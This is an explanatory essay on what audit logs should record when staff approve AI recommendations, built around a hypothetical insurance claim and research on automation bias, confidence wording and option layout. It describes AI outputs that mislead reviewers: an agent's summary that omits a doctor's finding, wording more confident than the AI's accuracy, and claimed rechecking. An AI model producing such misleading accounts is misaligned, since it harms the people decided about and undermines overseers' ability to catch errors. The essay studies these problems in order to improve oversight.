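# Audit records for human decisions made with AI recommendations

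## Why a recorded approval does not show how a decision was made

In many offices, an AI system now studies a case and recommends an outcome, and a member of staff, called the reviewer, accepts or changes the recommendation. Banks work this way with credit applications, employers with job candidates and insurers with claims. Organisations log these decisions for their managers and for the auditors, courts and regulators who may ask about them later. Several bodies of law expect a person to have taken a real part in the decision. When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, the log usually holds a name or staff number, a time and an action, which in most software is a click.

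A recorded approval is good evidence that somebody clicked, but poor evidence of how that person reached the decision, because a careful reviewer and an inattentive one leave the same trace. A decision record is everything the organisation logs about one decision. It could show more if it included what the screen showed and what the reviewer did, but many systems record less than that. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a paper on measuring how companies use AI, points out that nobody can recognise an override without linking a later human action to an earlier AI output, and that production systems often do not record this link.

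### One claim, one line in the log

In a hypothetical case, a woman claims on her disability insurance. An AI agent, a system that works through a task in several steps without a person directing each one, reviews the six documents in her file and recommends that the insurer refuse the claim. Its 180-word summary describes her as fit for desk work. The summary omits a doctor's finding, in a 1,900-word medical report in the file, that she cannot sit for longer than half an hour. The insurer's log records the case in one line, "refusal approved by reviewer 14 at 10:32".

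When the claimant complains, someone at the insurer has to work out what happened at 10:32, but the log entry would be the same in each of three possible cases. Reviewer 14 may have read the medical report, weighed it against the other five documents and concluded that the policy did not cover her. This is independent judgement, a view that the reviewer reached from the evidence and would hold without the recommendation. Reviewer 14 may instead have read the 180-word summary, found it plausible and clicked. This is deference, which means adopting the AI's recommendation without forming one's own judgement of the case. Or forty claims may have been waiting, and reviewer 14 clicked without reading even the summary.

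A recorded approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer should have refused. Learning later whether the decision was correct doesn't reliably show how careful the review was, because a careful reviewer can misjudge a medical report, and a reviewer who approves without looking will be right whenever the AI is right.

*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes employers that use automated tools to score job candidates. Most of them thought the tools merely supported their decisions, since a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. In one case study, the tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting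 them. The ICO treats those red rejections as solely automated decisions, whether or not the manager clicked to confirm them. A log of clicks would show that one manager handled all the candidates in the same software, but not which candidates' answers were weighed and which candidates were decided on colour alone.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. It also cites repeated warnings in the literature that reviewing outputs one by one becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the AI's text is fluent enough.

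### Automation bias and reliance

Reviewer 14 may be competent and still defer to the AI's recommendation. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it, in substance, as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes an older formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias can lead to commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system failed to detect it. Reviewer 14 could make both in the insurance claim, by accepting a mistaken refusal and by overlooking the doctor's finding because nothing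 in the summary pointed to it.

Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce the accuracy of human decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest experimental estimate from an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The product was simulated, and according to the review, the percentages should not be applied directly to practice. But a log of accepted suggestions from that experiment would record a radiologist's correct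 and mistaken readings in the same way. The review also raises the concern that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Experience did not fully protect the radiologists, which fits an older finding. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reported automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These findings are a reason to doubt the log line, but a general rate of bias cannot show how reviewer 14 handled this claim.

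Reliance is something a person does, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The paper separates reliance from appropriate reliance as well, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Raees and Papangelis argue that agreement with the AI does not show how the advice influenced the person, and they excluded from their review several studies that had measured little more than agreement or changes of mind.

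How much an approval reveals about reliance depends on the definition. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses a simple one, the proportion of AI recommendations that people follow. On that definition reviewer 14 relied on the AI, whatever happened at 10:32. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it more narrowly, as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own:

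γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation, and y_H is what the reviewer would have recommended before seeing it. When y_H and y_AI are the same, reliance is undefined because the reviewer had no differing judgment to give up. An approval log contains a and may also contain y_AI, but it doesn't contain y_H.

An approval rate does not show how often a reviewer gives way to the AI. Suppose reviewer 14 approves 95 of 100 recommendations, including every one that matches the reviewer's own view. If 95 match and the reviewer rejects the other five, then γ, the share of disagreements in which the reviewer gives way, is 0. If only 50 match and the reviewer approves 45 of the other 50, γ is 0.9.

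Guo and colleagues also assume that the human can make her own prediction and consults the AI before deciding, and they find it hard to conceive of reliance otherwise. A reviewer who never looked at the claim has no prediction of her own (y_H), so the formula cannot account for her approval. Her deference falls outside their definition of reliance, but the log records it the same way as any other approval.

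### What the insurer might want to know

Whether the missing information matters depends on why someone opens the log. One reason is to find out who is answerable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists audit trails and decision logs among the means of accountability in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The line about reviewer 14 serves this purpose fairly well because it identifies someone, but it does not show that reviewer 14 could have decided otherwise. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

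The claimant, by contrast, wants to know whether this decision was sound. Under the EDPS checklist, there should be clear evidence that every decision is traceable to its underlying grounds and justification, but the log line contains no grounds. The insurer could review the six documents and decide the claim again. That would show whether refusal was the right answer, but not why reviewer 14 approved it, which the claimant may also reasonably want to know.

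Managers and regulators may care less about this claim than about whether human review works across thousands of claims. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line between real-time oversight, in which a radiologist corrects one patient's report, and systemic oversight, which often acts on data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm. An obvious measure for systemic oversight is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Like a single approval, this rate is ambiguous. The law firm DLA Piper observes in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) that a process with almost no overrides may have an excellent system or reviewers who depend on it too much. Frequent correction doesn't guarantee good oversight either, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading such rates together with qualitative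 reviews of actual cases.

When a record shows only that a person approved an AI recommendation, an organisation cannot assume that the person's review improved the decision. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper's own method treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state as an assumption.

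A record can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Slipping test claims with known answers into the queue might show that the insurer's reviewers catch most mistakes, but it would not show what happened at 10:32. Likewise, a detailed account of how reviewer 14 handled one claim would reveal little about the department as a whole.

Ordinary practice adds to the problem by asking more of reviewers who disagree with the AI. The EDPS checklist calls for all overrides to be recorded and analysed, while approvals are checked through periodic audits and samples of the logs, with 10% as an example. DLA Piper notes that a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to justify the decision more fully than one who agrees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes requiring a documented reason for agreement as well, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.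 That would help, but reviewer 14 could copy a reason from the AI's summary in a few seconds.

### Four signals, and whose conduct they describe

Other signals depend less on what reviewers write about themselves. A record of framing strength, which is how strongly the wording and layout of a recommendation push towards one choice, would show whether reviewer 14 saw a tentative suggestion or something close to an announced result. A record of the option set, which covers the choices put before the reviewer, their order, any default and the effort each one takes, would show whether reviewer 14 had a practical alternative to approving. The insurer could use active review time, the time during which the case was on screen and the reviewer was plausibly attending to it, to tell whether there had been time to read 1,900 words, or even 180. A record of access to primary evidence, the original material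 on which the decision should rest rather than the AI's summary of it, would show whether reviewer 14 ever opened the medical report.

Framing and options are facts about the system and the people who designed and configured it, while review time and the opening of documents are facts about what the reviewer did. An investigator who confuses the two will blame the wrong party. Suppose the screen presented refusal as settled, let the reviewer approve it with one click, and required a page of justification for anything else. Reviewer 14 may still have been careless, but the insurer built a process that rewarded carelessness, and replacing reviewer 14 would leave that process in place for the next reviewer. If instead the summary had flagged the doctor's finding, paying the claim took no more effort than refusing it, and reviewer 14 had time to open the report but never did, the investigator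 would have reason to question reviewer 14.

Recorded facts about a reviewer's conduct may also reflect working conditions. Reviewer 14 may have spent twenty seconds on a claim because the queue allowed only that long, which is why the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift. Under the same checklist, failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", with an analysis of root causes.

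Evidence suggests that the conditions of review are often at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide to running AI systems that write software, describes an earlier study in which Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them. The guide advises anyone auditing an approval step to check first whether the reviewer receives the required evidence and whether a rejection blocks every path to the action. The author's own approval queue failed this audit, even though it was built specifically to keep certain decisions in human hands.

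In the insurance claim, the entry "medical report not opened" is incomplete because it does not show whether reviewer 14 could open the report. If the review screen had a link to the report, reviewer 14 chose not to open it. If the screen showed only the summary, and the six documents were in another system that reviewer 14 could not access, the report was not opened because of a fault in the software.

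## Recording how strongly the AI made its case

The recommendation that reviewer 14 approved might have read "The claim clearly fails; refuse" or "The file leans towards refusal, though the medical evidence is mixed". The log entry for 10:32 fits both, but only the second wording gives a reviewer a reason to open the medical report.

Framing strength has several parts that vary independently. For example, "The claim may well fail; refuse it" combines a tentative assessment with an unqualified instruction. The insurer will learn more from logging each part separately than from logging one overall impression of forcefulness.

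### Orders, hedges and pressure

Directive force is the extent to which a recommendation tells the reviewer what to do rather than describing the file. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested its effect on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man in crisis might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random. One group saw only the summaries. The other groups also saw a language model's output, either as a prescriptive recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). For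 some of these groups, the researchers had trained the model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

Without AI advice, the participants showed no measurable bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police (the chance of calling divided by the chance of not calling) were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man. The odds were 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary did not mention. When the same biased model only raised flags, neither disparity was statistically detectable.

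Adam and colleagues also measured how far the participants followed the model when it suggested the police:

| Participants and model | Prescriptive wording | Descriptive flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 (no detectable effect) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 (no detectable effect) |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 (no detectable effect) |

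Each figure is the factor by which the suggestion multiplied the odds of calling the police. Clinicians followed prescriptive advice about equally whether the model was biased or not, but they followed flags only from the unbiased model. Flags and prescriptive advice differ in more than tone, because a flag about violence also leaves the reader to work out what to do about it. The model was GPT-2, which is very old by now, though the result concerns how people respond to wording more than the quality of the model.

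A description can still favour one outcome. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI decision support, argues that descriptive systems leave the choice of action to a person without being neutral or free of values. A flag reading "possible exaggeration of symptoms" contains no order, but few reviewers would take it as a reason to pay. A scale for directive force should therefore cover only what the text tells the reviewer to do. Four points would be enough for the insurer:

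| Score | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Describes the file without naming an outcome | "The medical report and the employer's statement disagree." |
| 1 | Leans towards an outcome | "The file leans towards refusal." |
| 2 | Recommends an outcome | "We recommend refusing this claim." |
| 3 | Gives an order | "Refuse." |

Stated confidence is how sure the text makes the AI sound. Sometimes it is a number, which the insurer can copy into a separate field. More often it depends on hedges such as "possibly" and intensifiers such as "clearly", and small changes in these can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

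Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical. Participants who saw the AI's answers without hedges agreed with them 80.9% of the time, against 74.8% in the first-person group. The first-person group also answered correctly more often (72.8% against 63.9%). Agreement in the impersonal group was 77.6%, which did not differ reliably from either. The experiment doesn't settle whether the grammatical person matters, which is a reason for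 audit records to include the exact wording of a hedge as well as its presence.

Some hedges carry no information about the case. A few of the participants saw the AI's uncertainty as a way to avoid liability, and a reviewer could reasonably see a line such as "AI can make mistakes" the same way if it appears under every recommendation. The insurer should keep that line in the record but ignore it when scoring how confident each recommendation sounds.

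The evidence on appeals to urgency and authority is thinner. In the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI and professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7 pence more per person. The people it talked to also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire, including emotional activation, anticipated regret and pressure to escalate a commitment. But the researchers had told the AI to use only one of the seven, concrete information about what a donation achieves, and they warn that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Asking reviewer 14 afterwards whether the recommendation felt pushy would have the same weakness. It is safer to mark the appeals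 in the text, such as "decide before 11:00" or "in line with medical guidelines", and to note whether the deadline or guideline exists.

An AI can also claim authority by describing how carefully it worked. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied such accounts, which it calls procedural traces. The overseers were five language models, with no humans among them. They accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks and were always shown the evidence that exposed any error. The trace ranged from no steps to eight, one of which claimed that the assistant had rechecked the requirement that a wrong recommendation violated.

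Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but they rejected more correct recommendations when the traces were longer. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% in the most affected model and barely changed in two models from Anthropic. This was partly because the overseers could not tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. People might well trust a trace instead, but the experiment included no people, so it cannot show whether they do. The insurer can at least log a sentence such as "I checked all six documents" and compare it with the agent's own record of the files it opened.

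### Layout, length and the number of claims

Visual emphasis covers type size, colour, icons and position on the screen. A red banner reading "REFUSE" is more forceful than the same word in the last line of a paragraph. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked an AI's uncertainty on single tokens (words or parts of words), on relations within the answer or on the answer as a whole. People who saw the token markings agreed with the AI more often, and they were more confident in their own final answers than people who saw the relation markings. Yet their reported confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between displays. So a layout can change what people decide without changing what they report about the AI, and the record needs the layout itself. (Defaults and the order of the buttons also belong to the layout, but they affect the choice on offer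 more than the case made for it.)

The record should also include the explanation's length, because people tend to read longer explanations as more confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right, based only on its explanation. In one experiment, the explanations varied in wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and in length. More confident wording and extra length both raised people's confidence in the answer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.54 for the long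 explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a negligible difference.

A text can also persuade through the number of claims it contains. In attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved people's views on UK policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers limited an AI to the length and speed of human messages, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

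The AI systems in those experiments used fewer intensifiers and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for both did not reduce the AI's advantage, so counting forceful words would not have revealed it. The participants spent about 15 minutes with a system instructed to persuade them, while reviewer 14 had a 180-word summary from an agent assigned to assess an insurance claim. The experiments' figures therefore don't apply to the insurer's reviewers, but counting words and checkable claims takes little effort, and the insurer could then see whether its reviewers more often approve recommendations with more checkable claims per word.

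### Why the exact text has to stay in the record

Any score discards most of the text. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the versions differed only in their first few words, and a log that stored only "AI answer: yes" would have recorded them as identical. The insurer should therefore keep the exact words that reviewer 14 saw and compute scores from them later.

Running the agent again will not reliably recover those words, because language models can respond differently to the same input. Chen and colleagues gave each overseer the same prompt three times, and one of the five overseers changed its decision in about 17% of the test conditions. The record must also contain the text as it appeared on the reviewer's screen, because the insurer's software may shorten the agent's summary, drop a closing caveat or add a coloured badge. A screen capture preserves what the reviewer saw, but plain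 text is easier to search and score.

Scoring methods also improve. In November 2024, the most accurate method compared in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained for the purpose. By March 2025, they had found that a freely downloadable Llama model made smaller errors on average. An insurer could score all its old recommendations again with the better method if it had kept the recommendations themselves and not only their 2024 scores. It would need to store each new score beside the old one, with the name and version of the scorer.

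### Word lists, classifiers and raters

The simplest scorer is a word list, which adds points for "clearly" and "certainly" and subtracts them for "may" and "possibly". It costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time, and anyone can check how it reached a score. But it misses the force of a recommendation that just says "Refuse", because that contains no intensifier. It would also add points for "the claimant clearly states that she cannot sit" in a recommendation to refuse, even though "clearly" there strengthens the case against refusal.

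People don't use certainty words mainly to express certainty. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, but only 104 times in answers. This is presumably because people asking for help write things like "I'm sure this is simple." A word list is therefore a weak measure of how strongly the AI made its case, though it is still useful for finding recommendations that contain a particular phrase.

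A trained classifier learns from examples that people have rated. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing, and had 14 coders rate how assertive each text was. Their best classifier in the first round had less than half the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the human ratings) of earlier methods, one of which relied on a vocabulary of certainty words. Classifiers can do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. An older one had an error of 0.83 on the scientific dataset it was trained on and 2.31 on the Reddit arguments. Insurance recommendations resemble neither, so the insurer would have to test any classifier on a few hundred of its own recommendations.

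The researchers also asked 467 Americans to rate explanations written by an AI. The classifier's scores followed these ratings fairly well overall (a correlation of about 0.6), but hardly at all among explanations deliberately written to sound unassertive (0.05). So such a classifier can separate "The claim clearly fails" from "The file leans towards refusal", but may be no use for ranking two tentative recommendations.

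Either people or language models can apply a written scale. The scale needs a definition and examples for each level, such as those above for directive force. For stated confidence, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to produce the examples. The researchers prompted a model to give the same answer in 50 ways, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to declining to reply, and people then annotated the results. The insurer could do this with a typical refusal. Raters should see the recommendation as the reviewer saw it, without learning whether it was right or what the reviewer did, since a rater who knows that a refusal was a mistake may find its wording more reckless.

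Two raters should score the same sample independently so that the insurer can see how far a score depends on who gave it. For categories, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of recommendations as orders, and they agree on 90 out of 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. Chen and colleagues used kappa to check their coding of the reasons the overseers gave for rejecting correct work. Kappa was 0.89 between two language models, 0.87 between two people, and 0.71 to 0.76 between models and people. Because the models agreed with each other more closely than with the people, agreement between two models cannot replace a comparison with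 people.

For numerical ratings, researchers often report correlations. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, individual coders' ratings correlated with the average coder's at around 0.7. A correlation shows whether raters put the texts in a similar order, but two raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if one rater always scores 20 points higher. To support a claim that a recommendation sounds 95% sure, researchers also need to report the average difference between raters in points.

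Letting the agent that wrote the recommendation score its own framing is a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite work on self-preference, the tendency of language models to rate their own outputs more highly because they find them familiar, and they guarded against it by using a judge from outside their group of overseers. That tendency concerns quality, and may not apply to how a model rates its own forcefulness. A more basic problem is that the agent may report how sure it is instead of how sure it sounds. In Ghafouri and colleagues' survey sample, the correlation between a model's own certainty and the assertiveness of its wording was close to zero. Self-scoring may also miss changes in the agent. If an update makes it blunter and also changes how it rates bluntness, the scores may stay the same. Using a model from a different developer, checked against human ratings, avoids most of these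 problems.

### Overstatement

A forceful recommendation is a problem only if the AI is right less often than it sounds. Overstatement is the confidence that a recommendation expresses minus the measured accuracy of comparable recommendations:

overstatement = c − a

Here c is the probability that a recommendation is right, as raters infer it from the wording, and a is the share of comparable recommendations that proved right. If raters read "The claim clearly fails; refuse" as 95% sure, and comparable recommendations prove right 65% of the time, the overstatement is 30 percentage points. A negative result means the AI is right more often than its wording suggests.

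Readers often overestimate an AI's accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to each answer, which users normally don't see. The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than people's confidence did. It also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long superseded.

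Using the model's own confidence in place of *a* saves work but can hide part of the overstatement. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. If the insurer's agent gave itself an 80% chance of being right, comparing that with the 95% would put the overstatement at 15 points, half its real size.

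The accuracy figure has to come from decisions made without the AI. The best source is a random sample of past recommendations, including those that reviewers rejected. Two experienced claims staff decide each case again from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first outcome, and a third person settles any disagreement. Test claims with known answers, called seeded cases, also work if they are as hard as real ones. Complaints and appeals are a poorer source because claimants who were wrongly paid do not complain, and some who were wrongly refused give up. The worst source is the reviewers' own approvals. If reviewers approve 95% of confident refusals because they defer to the AI, and the insurer counts every approval as a correct recommendation, the measured accuracy is 95%, which hides the AI's overstatement.

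Even a good sample leaves some uncertainty. If 65 of 100 sampled recommendations were right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 74%, so the overstatement could be between 21 and 39 points. With 400 cases, that range narrows to about 25 to 35 points. Disagreement between raters about the 95% figure adds to the uncertainty.

The result also depends on which cases count as comparable. They should at least share the model version, the type of claim, the recommended outcome and roughly the same strength of wording. The insurer should fix these criteria before it looks at the results, or it could choose whichever group gives the most flattering figure. It should also report overstatement separately for each strength of wording, because 30 points of overstatement at one strength and 30 points of understatement at another can average to zero. Expected calibration error, the measure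 that Steyvers and colleagues use, avoids this by averaging the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the AI overstated or understated its case.

### When the evidence is strong

One objection is that some claims clearly fail, and an AI should be free to say so. A cautious tone can also make people less accurate. Hedging a correct answer lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% in Kim and colleagues' first-person group, and from 94.8% to 83.1% in the impersonal group. Hedging wrong answers raised accuracy by more than that in both groups, but the system was wrong half the time. Moore finds that models are underconfident on the easiest tasks, so an insurer that required hedges everywhere would worsen understatement where the AI is most reliable.

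The definition of overstatement already allows for this. If such refusals proved right 97% of the time, "The claim clearly fails" would understate the AI's accuracy by two points, so it would not count as an overstatement. But the objection is a reason to be careful with broad groups, which can mislead. Suppose that of 100 refusals with this wording, 40 concerned policies that had lapsed before the injury, and all 40 were right. The other 60 turned on medical evidence, and 25 of those were right. Overall accuracy is 65%, as before, but the wording understated the AI's accuracy by 5 points on the lapsed-policy claims and overstated it by 53 on the medical ones, which included reviewer 14's claim. Even the narrower figure describes a group of claims. A reader cannot tell from it that this refusal was wrong, or that the evidence in this file was weak, perhaps because the summary left out the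 doctor's finding.

Wording that matches the AI's accuracy may still weaken the review. When an AI is right 95% of the time and sounds 95% sure, the reviewer is there to catch the other 5%, which sound just as sure as the rest. In a simulation with their earlier data, Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence. People then became better at judging which answers to believe, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions became no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Reviewer 14 had six documents and presumably some training, so matched wording might help a claims reviewer more. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, design guidance that builds on Kim and colleagues' results, warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with the system's users.

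Strong evidence justifies a confident statement of fact more readily than it justifies an order. Whether to refuse a borderline claim also depends on how the insurer weighs a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment, and *Owning Decisions* points out that any system that recommends an action has to presuppose such value judgements. The statement "The policy lapsed on 3 March, eleven days before the injury" is fully confident but scores 0 for directive force, and reviewer 14 could check it in a minute.

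## Recording which alternatives the reviewer was shown

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation needs another way to deal with the claim, however cautiously the recommendation is worded. Reviewer 14's screen had two buttons, "approve refusal" and "other". Clicking "other" opened a menu with options to pay the claim, ask the claimant for more evidence or refer the file to a medical specialist. The claim depended on how long the claimant could sit, so more evidence or a specialist's opinion would probably have helped, but the first screen showed neither option.

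The insurer could truthfully tell a court that its reviewers choose among four outcomes. The claimant's lawyer could just as truthfully reply that reviewer 14 saw one outcome and a button marked "other". A record that separates four properties of an option would support both statements:

| Property | Meaning | In the insurance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The software and the reviewer's authority allow it | Refuse, pay, ask for evidence, refer |
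| Displayed | It is on the screen before the reviewer does anything | Refuse |
| Expanded | The reviewer opened it or its details | Unknown unless the software logs clicks on "other" |
| Seriously comparable | It comes with enough reasons, and little enough extra effort, for the reviewer to weigh it against the recommendation | Refuse only |

Software can automatically log which options were available, displayed and expanded, but a person has to judge whether an option was seriously comparable. Suppose the insurer put "pay in full without further checks" beside "refuse". The log would record two displayed options, but few careful reviewers would pay a disputed medical claim without checks, so refusal would still be the only practical choice on the screen.

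The insurer can detect such padding by looking at claims that experienced staff have decided again without seeing the recommendation. If staff never choose an option for a particular type of claim, displaying it for that type adds little. The insurer should check each type separately, because an option that is almost never right overall may be right for a small group of claimants.

### The contents of the option set

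The record should hold the label of every option exactly as it appeared and note which options were behind a menu. It should also hold each option's position and the rule that sorted the list. If the AI's top-ranked option always comes first, reviewers can identify it from its position, even when the screen shows no scores. The record should include screen size too, because an option at the bottom of a list may be visible on a large monitor and hidden on a laptop.

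A default is an option that takes effect unless the reviewer changes it. If the software preselects "refuse" and the reviewer presses Enter, an ordinary log will contain the same entry as if the reviewer had chosen "refuse" from a list with nothing preselected. The insurer therefore needs to record the starting state of each control and every change the reviewer made to it. A deadline can also work as a default. If the system refuses any claim still waiting at the end of the day, a reviewer can refuse a claim by doing nothing.

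The reasons for each option belong in the record, including options the AI did not recommend. Some recommendations contain a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason for choosing one outcome over a particular alternative. "Refuse rather than ask for more evidence, because the medical report is two weeks old" lets reviewer 14 check the reason for rejecting the alternative. "Refuse, because she is fit for desk work" does not mention an alternative. The alternative named in the explanation is also worth logging, since an AI that always compares its recommendation with the weakest option will always seem to have a good case.

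Options that the AI considered but withheld are harder to recover. If a model scores every outcome, the insurer can recover them by keeping the scores and the cut-off below which the software hides an option. An agent that writes free text may mention a specialist in its working notes but not in its summary, or may never write the idea down. The insurer could require such an agent to fill in a form with a score and a short reason for each of the four outcomes before writing its recommendation. The form would show whether an option left off the screen, such as "ask for more evidence", had scored almost as high as "refuse", though it would not capture everything that influenced the agent.

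### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Displaying an option does not make it easy to choose. The effort each option takes should be a field of its own in the record, and the insurer can fill it in by going through every path on its own screen:

| Effort | Approve refusal | Ask for more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 4 |
| Mandatory text | None | At least 50 words |
| Approval from someone else | None | Team leader |
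| Time allowed to reverse the decision | 1 day | 30 days |

These figures are hypothetical, but a real system reportedly has some of the same features. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants its staff should consider for immigration decisions or enforcement. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool through freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

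The Home Office describes the tool more neutrally in a statement that the ICO quotes. It says that staff consider each recommendation and either accept or reject it, that they have no targets for how many they accept or reject, and that IPIC only makes recommendations and is not an automated decision-making tool. This could all be true even if only rejections require an explanation. An official with no target for acceptances still has a reason to accept if rejecting takes longer and other cases are waiting.

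The claim about explanations is Privacy International's reading of the documents, and the group is campaigning against the tool. Case files give the claim some support. Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 the group sent the regulator a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second Home Office tool. Lawyers whom Privacy International quotes in connection with the complaint say officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. This could happen if acceptance required no explanation, but also if officials ignored a rule requiring one.

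Recording reasons only for rejections makes acceptances hard to examine, and the tool's mistakes reach the person concerned when an official accepts its recommendation. The Home Office might defend the difference on the grounds that reasons for rejections help it correct the tool. The different time limits also make acceptances harder to correct, since an official who notices a mistake a week later may still be able to change a rejection but not an acceptance.

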